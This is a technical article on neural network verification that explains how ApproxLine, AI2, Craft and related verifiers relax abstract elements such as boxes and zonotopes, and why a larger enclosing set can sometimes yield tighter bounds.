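Boxing a single segment saves no memory at first, since a box also takes two points to describe. It saves memory at later layers, because interval arithmetic never splits a box. Merging saves memory immediately by replacing, say, a hundred boxes with one. Both operations lose relationships between coordinates, and a merged box also includes the gaps between the boxes it replaces.

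A new box can also make other elements redundant, so the paper's pseudocode deletes every segment or box that lies inside it. To test containment, the program only has to compare two points with the bounds of the new box, whereas testing containment is difficult for zonotopes.

The useful settings for ApproxLine lie between two extremes. With no relaxation, it gives the same result as ExactLine. If it boxes the initial segment before the first layer, the whole analysis becomes interval arithmetic.

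### Choosing which segments to box

ApproxLine decides what to relax with a rule of thumb that has two parameters, a percentage p and a clustering parameter k. It applies the rule before each convolutional layer, and only to chains with more than 1,000 points. In a chain of t points, it starts at one end and boxes one segment after another until

- the chain ends,
- it has passed more than t/k endpoints, or
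- it meets a segment longer than the p-th percentile of the lengths in the chain.

It then merges the boxes from this run into one, skips the next segment and starts again on the rest.

In a chain of 10,000 points with p = 0.02 and k = 100, only about the shortest 2% of the segments qualify, and a run covers at most about 100 points. A larger p allows longer segments into the boxes, while a larger k keeps the boxes smaller. Setting p to 0 turns relaxation off.

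The program starts with these values. If the analysis runs out of memory, the program multiplies p by 1.5, lowers k by 5% and starts again. Ten restarts would raise p from 0.02 to its maximum of 1. In some experiments, Mirman and colleagues triple p each time instead. A result listed under p = 0.02 may therefore come from a much coarser analysis.

### A worked example

Mirman and colleagues work through an example with two-dimensional "images". The decoder maps the latent segment to a chain of four segments through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Each weight is the share of the latent segment mapped to that piece, and it need not be proportional to the piece's length. The first two pieces have the same weight, although their lengths are 2.24 and 0.5.

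The next layer is a ReLU. The first and third segments cross zero halfway along, so each splits into two pieces with half the weight.

| Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (−1, 3) | (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| | (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (−1, 3) to (−1, 3.5) | (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (−1, 3.5) to (1, 4.5) | (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| | (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
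| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

The first five pieces are short and close together. Boxing and merging them gives the box with corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) and weight 0.6. The last segment stays as it is. The analysis now stores four points instead of seven.

An affine layer follows, and the property requires the first output to be larger than the second. The whole box satisfies this, but the segment contains the output (2.75, 3), which does not. At least 60% of the latent segment therefore gives the right answer. The exact analysis also gives 60% when we count only the pieces that satisfy the condition throughout, so the relaxation has not weakened this bound.

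### Relaxing a set of distributions

ApproxLine can bound the probability that a randomly chosen point on the latent segment satisfies a property. This is more informative than a plain "unknown" when the property fails for a few images on the line.

Here an abstract element describes a set of probability distributions over activation vectors. A segment represents the uniform distribution on it. A box represents every distribution on it, because the analysis no longer tracks where inside the box the probability lies. The element contains every mixture, with the given weights, of one distribution from each segment and box.

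Relaxation enlarges the set of possible distributions. The uniform distribution on a segment is one of the distributions on its bounding box, so replacing the segment with the box keeps the true distribution and adds others. The box keeps the segment's weight, and a merged box gets the sum of the weights of its parts. The proof by induction still works, with distributions in place of points.

At the output, the program cuts the segments wherever they cross the boundary of the acceptable set and adds up the weights of the pieces inside. Call this sum e. The bounds are

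lower bound = e + the total weight of the boxes wholly inside the acceptable set,

upper bound = e + the total weight of the boxes that are at least partly inside.

The gap between the bounds is therefore the total weight of the boxes that cross the boundary. Even a large box adds nothing to the gap if it lies entirely on one side.

Two simple conditions on the values just after the ReLU in the worked example show the difference.

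| Analysis | Points stored | Probability that x₁ ≤ 3 | Probability that x₂ ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments (exact) | 7 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| One box and one segment | 4 | 0.92 | 0.24 to 0.84 |
| One box around everything | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For x₁ ≤ 3, the whole small box and 80% of the remaining segment lie inside the acceptable set, which gives 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92. For x₂ ≥ 3, the boundary cuts through the box, so its whole weight of 0.6 is uncertain.

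The heuristic uses only segment length. A short segment makes a small box, which is less likely to cross the boundary, but if the box does cross, the loss depends on how much probability the segment carries. A short segment that carries much of the probability can therefore be a poor choice to box.

The last row of the table applies to any analysis that uses a single convex set. Such an analysis can show that the probability is 1 or that it is 0. Otherwise, it returns the whole range from 0 to 1.

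### Experiments on faces and digits

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector 24,676. They randomly chose 100 pairs of photographs with identical attribute labels. For each pair, they bounded the share of the line between the two photographs' codes on which the detector's answer stayed the same, then averaged the bounds over pairs and attributes. If an analysis ran out of memory or took more than 60 seconds, they used the bounds 0 and 1.

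ApproxLine's average lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart, and it took less than 30 seconds. It must have finished on all 100 pairs, because a single failure would have added 0.01 to the average gap. The exact analysis often ran out of graphics memory, which made its average bounds much wider than ApproxLine's. Hybrid zonotopes were the fastest method but proved nothing.

Random sampling, the other alternative, gave bounds that held only with 99.99% confidence, and it often ran out of time. At this confidence level, bounds 0.002 apart require about 5,000 sampled images if all of them agree, but almost four million if half do. ApproxLine's bounds are certain, apart from rounding errors.

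Ordinary zonotopes needed too much memory for the face networks, so Mirman and colleagues compared them with the exact analysis and ApproxLine on MNIST. On 100 pairs of digits, two zonotope analyses were fast but again proved nothing. The exact analysis no longer ran out of memory and gave perfect bounds, but it took more than twice as long as ApproxLine with p = 0.95 and k = 25. The size of these networks is unclear, because the main text lists 74,128 neurons for the decoder and the appendix lists 14,512.

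The zonotopes' failure is consistent with the argument about double exposures but does not confirm it, because zonotopes also lose precision at every unstable ReLU. The comparison puts zonotopes at some disadvantage, since the experiments did not include a version that divides the latent line into short pieces and encloses each in its own zonotope. Such a version would allow probabilities between 0 and 1.

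In a further experiment with one face and its mirror image, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct at every angle for each of four autoencoders. The attributes it could not prove correct did change somewhere along the line, so relaxation did not prevent any proofs here. In another experiment, the line ran from a face to the same face with a moustache, and ApproxLine proved that the detector's answers for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", did not change. For "no beard", the probability of an unchanged answer lay between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

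These results concern the decoder and the detector together. If an answer changes, the detector may be wrong, or the decoder may have produced a face that really does look different.

### Bounded unions of zonotopes

AI2 used unions of zonotopes two years before ApproxLine. To apply a ReLU to one coordinate, it divides a zonotope into a part where the coordinate is negative and a part where it is not. An analysis limited to a single zonotope must join the two results immediately. A union can keep both, but the number of zonotopes may then double with every unstable neuron, so Gehr and colleagues cap it at N. Above the cap, AI2 joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until N remain.

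Merging elements whose centres are close can still lose a lot of precision. If a horizontal and a vertical segment, each 20 units long, cross at their midpoints, their centres coincide, but any convex set that contains both has an area of at least 200. Merging two short parallel segments one unit apart would add much less area, even though their centres are farther apart. Within a run, ApproxLine's rule avoids merging long crossing segments because it joins only neighbouring short ones.

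ApproxLine can cut a segment in two exactly, but part of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so AI2 has to enlarge each half when it splits one. However, AI2's zonotopes can cover full-dimensional input regions, and after a merge they can keep some of the links between coordinates, which ApproxLine's boxes lose.

Gehr and colleagues tested unions on image classifiers with nine layers of 200 neurons, using ten images and six limits on how much the pixels could brighten. On MNIST, they proved 43 of the 60 properties with one zonotope, compared with 11 with a box. With up to 64 zonotopes, they proved more properties at each of the four brightness limits where one zonotope had not been enough to prove all ten. On CIFAR-10, they proved more at every such limit except the largest. Since there were only ten images per limit, some of these gains may come from a single image. The running time grew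 polynomially with N, and every run finished within an hour.

AI2 also verified straight lines in pixel space that run from an image in the direction of a known attack. One zonotope was enough to describe such a line, because the average of its endpoints is also one of the images to check. AI2 could verify an average distance of 0.026 for an undefended MNIST network and 0.209 for the best-defended one. Convex methods can therefore handle straight lines, but they have difficulty when a decoder bends them.

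### Later work on generative models

Mirman and colleagues developed ApproxLine into GenProve, which gives both kinds of guarantee for changes such as a person's age, hair colour or head position. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) note that GenProve's deterministic version proved 23.8% of the properties for a model with 64,000 activations. Some of the unproved properties may have been false.

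They also raise the more basic objection that verifying through a decoder tests the classifier on the decoder's images, which may be blurrier and less varied than real ones. For example, if the decoder cannot generate glasses, a proof may seem to show that glasses do not affect the classifier, even though no image contained any. Changing the relaxation cannot fix this, because the exact analysis has the same problem.

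Hanspal and Lomuscio leave the decoder out of the proof. They attach an invertible encoder to an intermediate layer of the classifier, define the segment in the encoder's latent space, and run the encoder backwards to obtain the classifier's features. The verifier then has to analyse only the inverted encoder and the classifier's last layers. On 100 pairs of mirrored faces, it proved 88 to 99 properties, depending on the layer, and took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds on average for each. When the proof included a large decoder of about 200,000 activations, the same verifier proved none and left 58 undecided after about 800 seconds each. These results do not test GenProve, because the verifier was a general one based on linear programming. The two approaches also define different sets of inputs, and Hanspal and Lomuscio's set depends on the classifier being verified.

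In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) question whether a line between the latent codes of two images represents only the intended change. A line between the codes of two faces may change the person's gender as well as the angle of the head. A line from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90. Their system, GCert, retrains the generative model slightly so that each kind of change has its own direction in the latent space and the image changes smoothly along it. A segment in that direction should then contain only the intended images.

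GCert can pass this segment through the networks exactly. For L layers of at most N neurons, Yuan and colleagues give a complexity of O((N²)^L), compared with O((2^N)^L) for a complete analysis of a full-dimensional region. The first bound is polynomial in N when L is fixed, but it can be very large for deep networks, so relaxation remains useful. The accompanying code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, connects GCert to GenProve, ExactLine and AI2.

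A proof along a line in latent space does not cover the codes off that line. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead divides the codes of driving images into convex polytopes and verifies a vehicle's controller on each. The images include ones with changed brightness and motion blur. The polytopes are convex in latent space, where a mixture of two codes still decodes to one image rather than two overlaid images.

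*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses unions of boxes to make generative models produce only planned routes that meet a given requirement. The method looks for boxes of codes from which every route meets the requirement, expands each box for as long as a verifier can still prove this, and then restricts the model to the union. Unlike ApproxLine's boxes, which must contain every reachable point, these boxes must contain only good codes.

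The boxes do not overlap and the codes follow a standard normal distribution, so Giacomarra and colleagues can calculate the probability of the union exactly. This probability may be very small when codes have many dimensions. A box that extends one standard deviation either way in each coordinate contains 47% of the codes in two dimensions, but only about five in a million in 32. Such a box is enough to generate safe routes, but it gives little information about the model's behaviour on the remaining codes.

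## How can a larger set lead to a more precise answer?

A larger set can lead to a more precise answer because a verifier computes an enclosure, a set that contains all the true outputs, and the enclosure it computes from a larger element is sometimes tighter. If A ⊆ A', the exact output set of A' contains that of A, so any gain in precision must come from the analysis. It can come from the transformer, the links between an element and the inputs, the stopping test of a loop, or the memory and time that the enlargement frees.

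### A transformer that suits the larger element better

Take the line segment of all points (e, e) with e between −1 and 1. A ReLU layer turns each point into (y₁, y₂), and the next neuron computes y₁ + y₂. The true sum lies between 0 and 2.

The segment is a zonotope with the single generator (1, 1). With l = −1 and u = 1, the standard transformer uses the slope 1/2 and writes

y₁ = e/2 + 1/4 + β₁/4 and y₂ = e/2 + 1/4 + β₂/4.

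The sum is e + 1/2 + (β₁ + β₂)/4, which ranges over [−1, 2]. The lower bound is too low because the parallelogram around each ReLU reaches down to −1/2 at e = −1, and the sum adds these two values.

If we enlarge the segment to the box [−1, 1]² before the ReLU, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]² after the ReLU and [0, 2] for the sum, which is exact. Replacing a set of area 0 with one of area 4 therefore improved the bound.

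The improvement requires changing the transformer as well as the element. If the verifier represents the box as a zonotope with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) but keeps the standard zonotope ReLU, each output can still be as low as −1/2, and the sum again ranges over [−1, 2]. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, still applies this transformer to each neuron independently.

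Enlarging to a box can also make the answer less precise. Suppose the network carries x past the ReLU and computes ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. In the zonotope, the two copies of x/2 cancel and leave 1/4 + β/4, so the range is exactly [0, 1/2]. The box analysis subtracts [−1/2, 1/2] from [0, 1] and gets [−1/2, 3/2].

| Output | True range | Zonotope | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ + y₂ | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
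| y₁ − y₂ | 0 | [−1/2, 1/2] | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − x/2 | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] | [−1/2, 3/2] |

The first two rows come from the same segment and ReLU layer, so even with both fixed, the better choice depends on the weights that follow.

Even within one abstract domain, a single transformer can fail to be monotone, so a larger input set can give a tighter result. Let the output be ReLU(x) − 3x/4. For x in [−1, 1], the standard zonotope transformer for ReLU has slope 1/2, which gives an output range of [−1/4, 3/4]. If the verifier first enlarges the interval to [−1, 3], the slope becomes 3/4, the terms in x cancel, and the output range is [0, 3/4], which is the true range on both intervals.

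DeepPoly has the same property because it chooses its lower line based on whether u exceeds −l. For x in [−1, 1] it uses y ≥ 0, which gives y − x ≥ −1. For x in [−1, 2] it uses y ≥ x, which gives y − x ≥ 0. A verifier can therefore get a looser bound on part of an input region than on the whole.

In these examples the trouble comes from slopes that depend on the bounds. For a fixed slope λ between 0 and 1, the difference ReLU(x) − λx is 0 at x = 0 and largest at one end of the interval, so it lies between

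0 and max((1 − λ)u, −λl).

Enlarging the interval cannot lower this maximum, so if every slope is fixed in advance, the zonotope transformer is monotone and enlarging the input cannot tighten any bound. Choosing different slopes can also achieve the gains above without enlargement. Slope 0 for both neurons gives [0, 2] for the sum on the original segment, and slope 3/4 gives [0, 3/4] on the original interval. A verifier that found the best slopes for each output would not need to enlarge the set, but in a deep network the search may end far from the best slopes.

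### Keeping intervals beside the zonotope

The verifier can recover the box's gain in precision more simply by storing an interval for each neuron alongside the zonotope, which takes two more numbers per neuron. In the example, the zonotope gives [−1, 2] for the sum and the intervals give [0, 2]. Both are valid, so the verifier can keep their intersection. Because interval arithmetic is monotone, also tightening the intervals with the zonotope's ranges at every layer makes them at least as tight as those the verifier would get by switching to boxes at any one layer.

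The intervals can also help to choose the slopes. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) present an operator in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* that intersects the two ranges of each neuron and applies the standard formula to the result. They call the improvement very minor when the intervals come from plain interval arithmetic. Tighter intervals from another verifier helped more. On an MNIST network with 960 neurons, these intervals raised the lower bound on the output from −16.52 to −13.02 early in the analysis, and from −5.63 to −4.47 at the end.

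The verifier should keep the intervals after using them in this way. Suppose the neuron that computes y₁ + y₂ has a ReLU of its own. The intersection of [−1, 2] and [0, 2] is [0, 2], so the operator treats the neuron as stable and passes the zonotope through unchanged, with the range [−1, 2]. The standard formula would have used slope 2/3 and returned [−2/3, 2], so the extra information has made the zonotope wider. This case is an exception to the claim by Jordan and colleagues that their zonotope always lies strictly inside the standard one. The result is still sound, because the true values lie in both the zonotope and the interval. Here the interval [0, 2] is exact.

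### A larger set that keeps its link to the input

A verifier can also lose precision by choosing the smaller of two sets, if that set no longer records how its points depend on the input. For example, a program in Goubault and Putot's *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* takes x between −1 and 1, sets y to x + 1 or x − 1, and then subtracts a saved copy of x from y. The true result is therefore always 1 or −1.

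The pairs (x, y) form two separate line segments, from (−1, −2) to (0, −1) and from (0, 1) to (1, 2). Here are two zonotopes that contain both:

Z₁: x = ε₁, y = ε₁ + η₁

Z₂: x = −0.5η₂ − 0.5η₃, y = −1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃

All multipliers range over [−1, 1]. The multiplier ε₁ stands for the program's input, while η₁, η₂ and η₃ are new. On the two segments, x − y and y − 3x both stay between −1 and 1, and these bounds define Z₂. Z₂ has area 2 and lies strictly inside Z₁, which has area 4.

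The main program subtracts its saved input, ε₁. With Z₁ the result is

ε₁ + η₁ − ε₁ = η₁, which lies in [−1, 1].

With Z₂ it is

−1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃ − ε₁, which lies in [−3, 3].

In Z₂, y stays close to its own x, since y − x = −η₂. But nothing in Z₂ connects that x to the copy the main program saved before calling the function.

The paradox disappears if we compare triples (input, x, y) instead of pairs, because neither set of triples contains the other. In Z₁ the input always equals x, so it excludes the input −1 with x = 1 and y = 2, which Z₂ allows.

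Goubault and Putot build this into their definition of "smaller". They put the coefficients of multipliers such as ε₁ into a central matrix C, and those of the η's into a perturbation matrix P. An element X counts as smaller than Y only if

‖(C_X − C_Y)t‖₁ ≤ ‖P_Y t‖₁ − ‖P_X t‖₁ for every direction t,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Any change in the central coefficients thus needs enough spare room in Y's perturbation part to cover it. For Z₂ and Z₁ with t = (1, 1), the left side is 2 and the right side is 1 − 3 = −2, so Z₂ does not count as smaller. Under this order their transformers are monotone.

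Their second example shows how much such a link can tighten the error bounds. A program approximates the square root of x by z, for x between 1 and 2, and computes the error z² − x. By keeping the link between z and x, the analysis shows that the error stays within 0.19 of zero. Without the link, knowing that z lies between about 0.98 and 1.39 would only show that the error lies between about −1.03 and 0.93.

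The same problem can occur in a residual network, which adds a saved copy of earlier activations to the output of a later layer. If the verifier replaces an element with a tighter one that has new generators, the result of the later addition can be less precise.

### Slack that lets a loop close

For a network that repeats one layer until its output settles, enlargement can decide whether there is a proof at all. The prediction depends on the fixpoint, the value that a further step leaves unchanged. A small example is the loop

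s → s/2 + x,

where x stays fixed during the run and lies between −1 and 1. The fixpoint is s = 2x, so the set of all fixpoints is [−2, 2].

Starting from s = 0, interval arithmetic gives intervals around 0 with radii 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The radius approaches 2 but never reaches it, so no interval in the sequence contains every fixpoint. When x = 1, for example, the fixpoint is 2, which lies outside all of them.

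To decide when to stop, the verifier can test whether the next interval lies inside the current one. An interval of radius r is followed by one of radius r/2 + 1, which is at most r exactly when r is at least 2. The radii in the sequence above are always below 2, so it never passes the test.

If we enlarge the interval's radius from 1.75 to 2.25, the next radius is 2.125, so the test succeeds and the new interval contains all fixpoints. Further steps give 2.0625 and 2.03125. The excess over 2 halves each time, so the radius is close to 2 after a few steps. Enlarging the radius only to 1.9 would not have been enough, because the next radius would be 1.95.

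The transformer in this example is monotone, and the enlarged run has wider intervals at every later step. The enlarged run still gives the better answer, because the narrower intervals do not contain all the fixpoints and so cannot be used to prove anything about them.

### How Craft uses the slack

Craft, the verifier that Müller and colleagues built for monDEQs, relies on this effect. A monDEQ finds the vector z* that satisfies

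z* = ReLU(Wz* + Ux + b)

and applies a final affine layer to it. The form of W guarantees exactly one such vector for every input x. Since simply repeating the equation may diverge, a solver approaches z* in more careful steps, and Craft follows an abstract element through them.

The contraction theorem justifies the stopping test. Let S be an element that contains the solver's current state for every input in the region, and let S' be the element that a sound transformer computes from S. If S' lies inside S, then S' contains the fixpoint for every input. The proof has three steps:

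- One real solver step takes every state in S to a state in S'.
- Since S' lies inside S, the next real step also ends in S', and so does every step after it.
- The real states converge to the fixpoint, and S' contains the limit because it is a closed set.

This argument follows real states. The next abstract element may extend outside S', because the transformer need not be monotone. Continuing is still sound, because a solver step leaves each fixpoint unchanged, so a sound transformer applied to an element that contains all the fixpoints returns an element that also contains them. Craft can therefore take more steps after containment and check the property on each result.

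Craft adds the slack when it consolidates the generators. Instead of the usual coefficients |Ã⁻¹A|1, it uses

c = (1 + w_mul)|Ã⁻¹A|1 + w_add 1.

The first parameter, w_mul, lengthens every new generator in proportion, and the second, w_add, adds a fixed amount. For the fully connected MNIST networks, w_mul = 0.001 and w_add = 0.01. Such small amounts are also enough in the example loop. If the verifier enlarges the interval this way before every step, containment occurs at the eighth step, when the radius goes from about 2.008 to 2.004. On CIFAR-10, Craft starts with the same values and multiplies w_mul by 1.1 and w_add by 1.2 every second iteration.

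Müller and colleagues tested the parts of Craft on 100 MNIST images and a network with 87 hidden values, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.05. A strong attack failed on 75 of the images, so no sound verifier could certify more than that.

| Version of Craft | Images with containment | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| No expansion | 50 | 9 | 18.9 |
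| Only elements that lie inside their predecessor | 100 | 0 | 7.1 |
| No slope optimisation | 100 | 24 | 7.8 |
| Boxes only | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |

Without expansion, Craft found no sound enclosure of the fixpoints for half the images. It certified 9 of the other 50, a smaller share than the 30 of 100 it certified with expansion. The third row shows that expansion must be followed by tightening to certify images. An element passes the containment test only while it is still loose, and none of the elements that passed was tight enough to certify an image.

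The ablation covers one network, and expansion is not always necessary. For a convolutional MNIST network with 648 hidden values, Craft reached containment on all 100 images without expansion.

### Expansion and widening

Expansion resembles widening, which program analysts have used since the 1970s to make loop analysis terminate. The usual method combines each new set of states with the earlier ones, so the sets only grow. If they would grow forever, widening replaces the current set with a much larger one that further steps do not enlarge.

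*Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) gives an example in which a counter i starts at 0, sometimes increases by 1, and returns to 0 when it exceeds 42. The analysis must prove that i < 1000. Interval analysis computes [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and then widens to [0, ∞), which is too large to prove the bound. If the analysis starts from the larger set 0 ≤ i ≤ 42 instead, one pass through the loop returns [0, 42] again and the proof succeeds. As in the halving loop, i cannot leave the larger starting set. Monniaux warns that this can surprise users, who expect more information about the start to help.

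*Improving Strategies via SMT Solving* (2011) describes the same effect and avoids it without widening. For the counter, one can directly calculate which intervals [0, h] the loop cannot leave and take the smallest, [0, 42]. Another option is threshold widening. As *Taking out the Toxic Trash* (2025) explains, it always moves to the next threshold that covers the new values. With thresholds 10, 42 and 100, the analysis of the counter would go from [0, 10] to [0, 42] and stop. This works only if someone has chosen a suitable threshold.

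Widening can also make a more expressive domain less precise than a simpler one. In another of Monniaux's programs, i is always 0 or 1, while j can grow without limit. An analysis with polygons finds triangles with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, n), where n grows at each step. The slanted edge keeps moving, so widening deletes it, which also removes the upper limit on i. If the analysis enlarged each triangle to its bounding box before widening, the edge i = 1 would stay in place and widening would delete only the limit on j.

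Expansion in Craft has a different purpose from widening. Widening has to end a sequence that would otherwise grow forever, and its result must cover every state that the loop passes through. Craft does not unite the states from different steps, because only the final state matters for the prediction. Its successive elements usually overlap without either containing the other, unlike the nested intervals of the halving loop. Expansion enlarges an element so that a later one can fit inside it, and the later steps then remove most of the excess.

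Müller and colleagues compared the two approaches on a program that computes square roots by repeated correction. They used no widening here, so the comparison is about uniting states.

| Inputs | True roots | Craft | Uniting the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 4.000 to 4.472 | 3.983 to 4.493 | 3.738 to 4.520 |
| 16 to 25 | 4.000 to 5.000 | 3.887 to 5.104 | 0 to ∞ |

Craft's intervals contain the exact roots, but the program stops slightly before it reaches them. To cover every value that the program can return, Müller and colleagues enlarge the final set of reciprocal roots by 0.0001 in each direction. For inputs from 16 to 20, this widens the range only slightly, to between 3.982 and 4.495.

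### Saving in one part of the analysis to spend in another

Using a larger element loses precision at that step, but it can make the final answer more precise if it saves memory or time that the analysis can use to gain more precision elsewhere. ApproxLine, for instance, replaces short segments with boxes so that it can follow the others exactly through networks on which the fully exact analysis runs out of memory. Craft's consolidation cut the running time on its smallest network almost fivefold. Müller and colleagues repeated the same solver steps with ordinary zonotopes and no consolidation, and found that this would not have verified any additional properties.

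Jordan and colleagues use a larger set to make an exact calculation possible. Their verifier, ZonoDual, gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the activations between them and adds a penalty for any difference between the copies. Every choice of penalties gives a valid lower bound on the network's output, and the verifier searches for penalties that raise this bound. For each choice, it has to minimise a weighted sum of activations and their ReLUs over a zonotope, which is as hard as verifying a two-layer network.

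ZonoDual therefore groups the coordinates in pairs and lets each pair vary independently of the others. The resulting set contains the original zonotope and lies inside its bounding box. For one pair, the zonotope is a polygon with at most 2m corners, where m is the number of generators. The minimum lies at a corner, at a point where the polygon crosses an axis, or at the origin, so the program can find all candidates in time proportional to m log m. It can then treat both ReLUs exactly. For the segment of points (e, e), this gives the true minimum of y₁ + y₂, which is 0, while the standard zonotope ReLU gives −1.

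The coarse sets also leave time for a longer search. On the 960-neuron network, 1,000 rounds of search with coordinates grouped in pairs took 6 seconds and gave a lower bound of −16.52. ZonoDual then kept the dual variables it had found and evaluated the bound once with larger groups, which raised it to −11.73 in another 1.4 seconds. More search and still larger groups raised the bound to −5.63 after a total of 169 seconds.

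Looser bounds that are faster to compute can also help when a verifier uses the saved time to divide the problem into smaller cases. Jordan and colleagues list published results for PRIMA, which encloses groups of neurons jointly, and β-CROWN, which computes looser bounds on many subproblems. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA verified 51.0% of the images in 159 seconds per image, and β-CROWN verified 69.9% in 102 seconds. On a small convolutional network, PRIMA verified 59.8% in 42 seconds and β-CROWN verified 72.7% in 7 seconds. CROWN, which computes fast bounds without dividing the problem, verified only about 16% on each network. The figures come from the paper that introduced β-CROWN, and the methods differ in more than the tightness of their bounds. Still, the results suggest that a loose bound is useful mainly when the verifier uses the time it saves.

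### Changing the description without changing the set

The correlation layers of Mirman and colleagues, which turn box terms into shared errors, also make later results more precise, but they use more memory. They are not relaxations, because they leave the set unchanged (γ(A') = γ(A)).

Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary independently between −1 and 1. One layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes u + v. The true value is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. If x₁ and x₂ are both in the box term, the analysis gives [−4, 4], because it no longer records that u and v share the same inputs. Turning x₂ alone into a shared error restores the exact range, because x₂ cancels in u + v. Turning only x₁ into a shared error leaves the result at [−4, 4].

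The best coordinates to correlate therefore depend on later weights, which the selection rules of Mirman and colleagues do not use. One rule correlates every coordinate. Others correlate evenly spaced coordinates, those with the largest upper bounds, or the largest in each small region of an image.

### Conditions for each gain

The transformer can give a more precise answer for a larger element only if it treats that element differently, for example by using another slope or interval arithmetic. This change must also improve precision under the later weights. In the segment example, it does so for y₁ + y₂ but not for y₁ − y₂. If the verifier already keeps intervals alongside its zonotopes, switching to boxes does not improve precision further.

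The link to the input matters only if a later step combines the element with something outside it, such as a saved input or an earlier layer. No later step does this in a plain chain of layers, where each layer uses only the one before it and the property concerns only the output, so preserving old multipliers has no advantage of this kind.

For a loop, the enlarged element has to shrink at the next step. If an interval of radius r leads to one of radius kr + 1, containment requires k < 1 and r ≥ 1/(1 − k). Here k is the factor in the abstract computation, which can exceed that of the real loop. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds an input between −1 and 1 to each coordinate. The real loop converges, but enclosing the rotated set in a new box multiplies the half-width by 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13. No square box centred on the origin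 can therefore pass the containment test, however large it is. A domain that represents the rotation exactly avoids this growth.

Saving memory or time makes the answer more precise only if a limit would otherwise have stopped the analysis or forced a coarser approximation elsewhere. On a network small enough for the exact analysis to finish, replacing segments with boxes may save time but cannot make the answer more precise.

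## Where should an analysis enlarge, and what can it do if the proof then fails?

An analysis should enlarge its elements as rarely as memory allows, and in a way that suits the weights of the next layer. If the proof then fails, the user must first determine whether the computed set is too loose or the network violates the requirement. If the set is too loose, the analysis can relax less or split the problem into smaller cases.

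### The wrapping effect

If an analysis encloses a square in a new box after each 45-degree rotation, the wrapping effect makes the box 32 times as wide after ten steps. The example goes back to Ramon Moore's work on interval arithmetic in the 1960s. A short calculation gives the growth for any angle.

Let the square have half-width r and its centre at the origin, and let a layer rotate it by an angle θ. The first coordinate of a rotated point is x cos θ − y sin θ. Since x and y both lie between −r and r, its largest value is

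r(|cos θ| + |sin θ|),

and the second coordinate has the same maximum. The new box is therefore wider than the old one by the factor |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 at 45 degrees. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) applies the same formula to a square of width 0.1. Eight rotations of 45 degrees bring the square back to its starting position, but by then the box is 1.6 wide.

The loss depends on how often the analysis replaces the set with its bounding box. Rotating a square by 90 degrees in one step adds no width, because the square lands on itself. Splitting the rotation into two 45-degree steps and boxing after each one doubles the width, and ninety one-degree steps make it about 4.7 times as wide. In the ten-step example, an analysis that keeps the rotated square exactly and boxes it only at the end loses nothing, because ten 45-degree rotations add up to one full turn plus a quarter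 turn.

The same happens with any weight matrices. The smallest box around the image of a box with half-widths r under a matrix W has half-widths |W|r, where the bars take the absolute value of each entry. Leaving the activation functions aside, L layers give

|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| r with a new box after every layer, and

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| r with a single box at the end.

Multiplying the matrices first never gives a larger result, because positive and negative terms can cancel. For a repeated step x → Ax + b, *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) expresses the difference through the spectral radius ρ, the long-run growth factor per step. The true values converge if ρ(A) is below 1, but whether the intervals converge depends on ρ(|A|), which can be above 1.

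Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, measured the effect in trained sequence models, which read a text one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. They defined looseness as the ratio of the loss in the computed bound to the loss that the network's actual sensitivity to small changes would cause. In some models, each step multiplies every number in the state by its own non-negative factor, so boxes do not wrap. The median looseness of ten such models changed only by factors between 0.69 and 1.06 when the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Boxes were still loose by factors of 508 to 178,000, but the loss arose within each step and did not compound from one step to the next.

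Other models rotate their state. On two of these, box bounds had a looseness of about 5 × 10⁶⁵ even with no preceding text. Xie and Alanwar replaced each box with a disk, which keeps its shape when it rotates. With the same weights and documents, the looseness stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 however long the text was. An analysis that has to enlarge at every step can therefore avoid the wrapping effect if the model allows a kind of shape that each step preserves.

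### Why the next layer determines the cost

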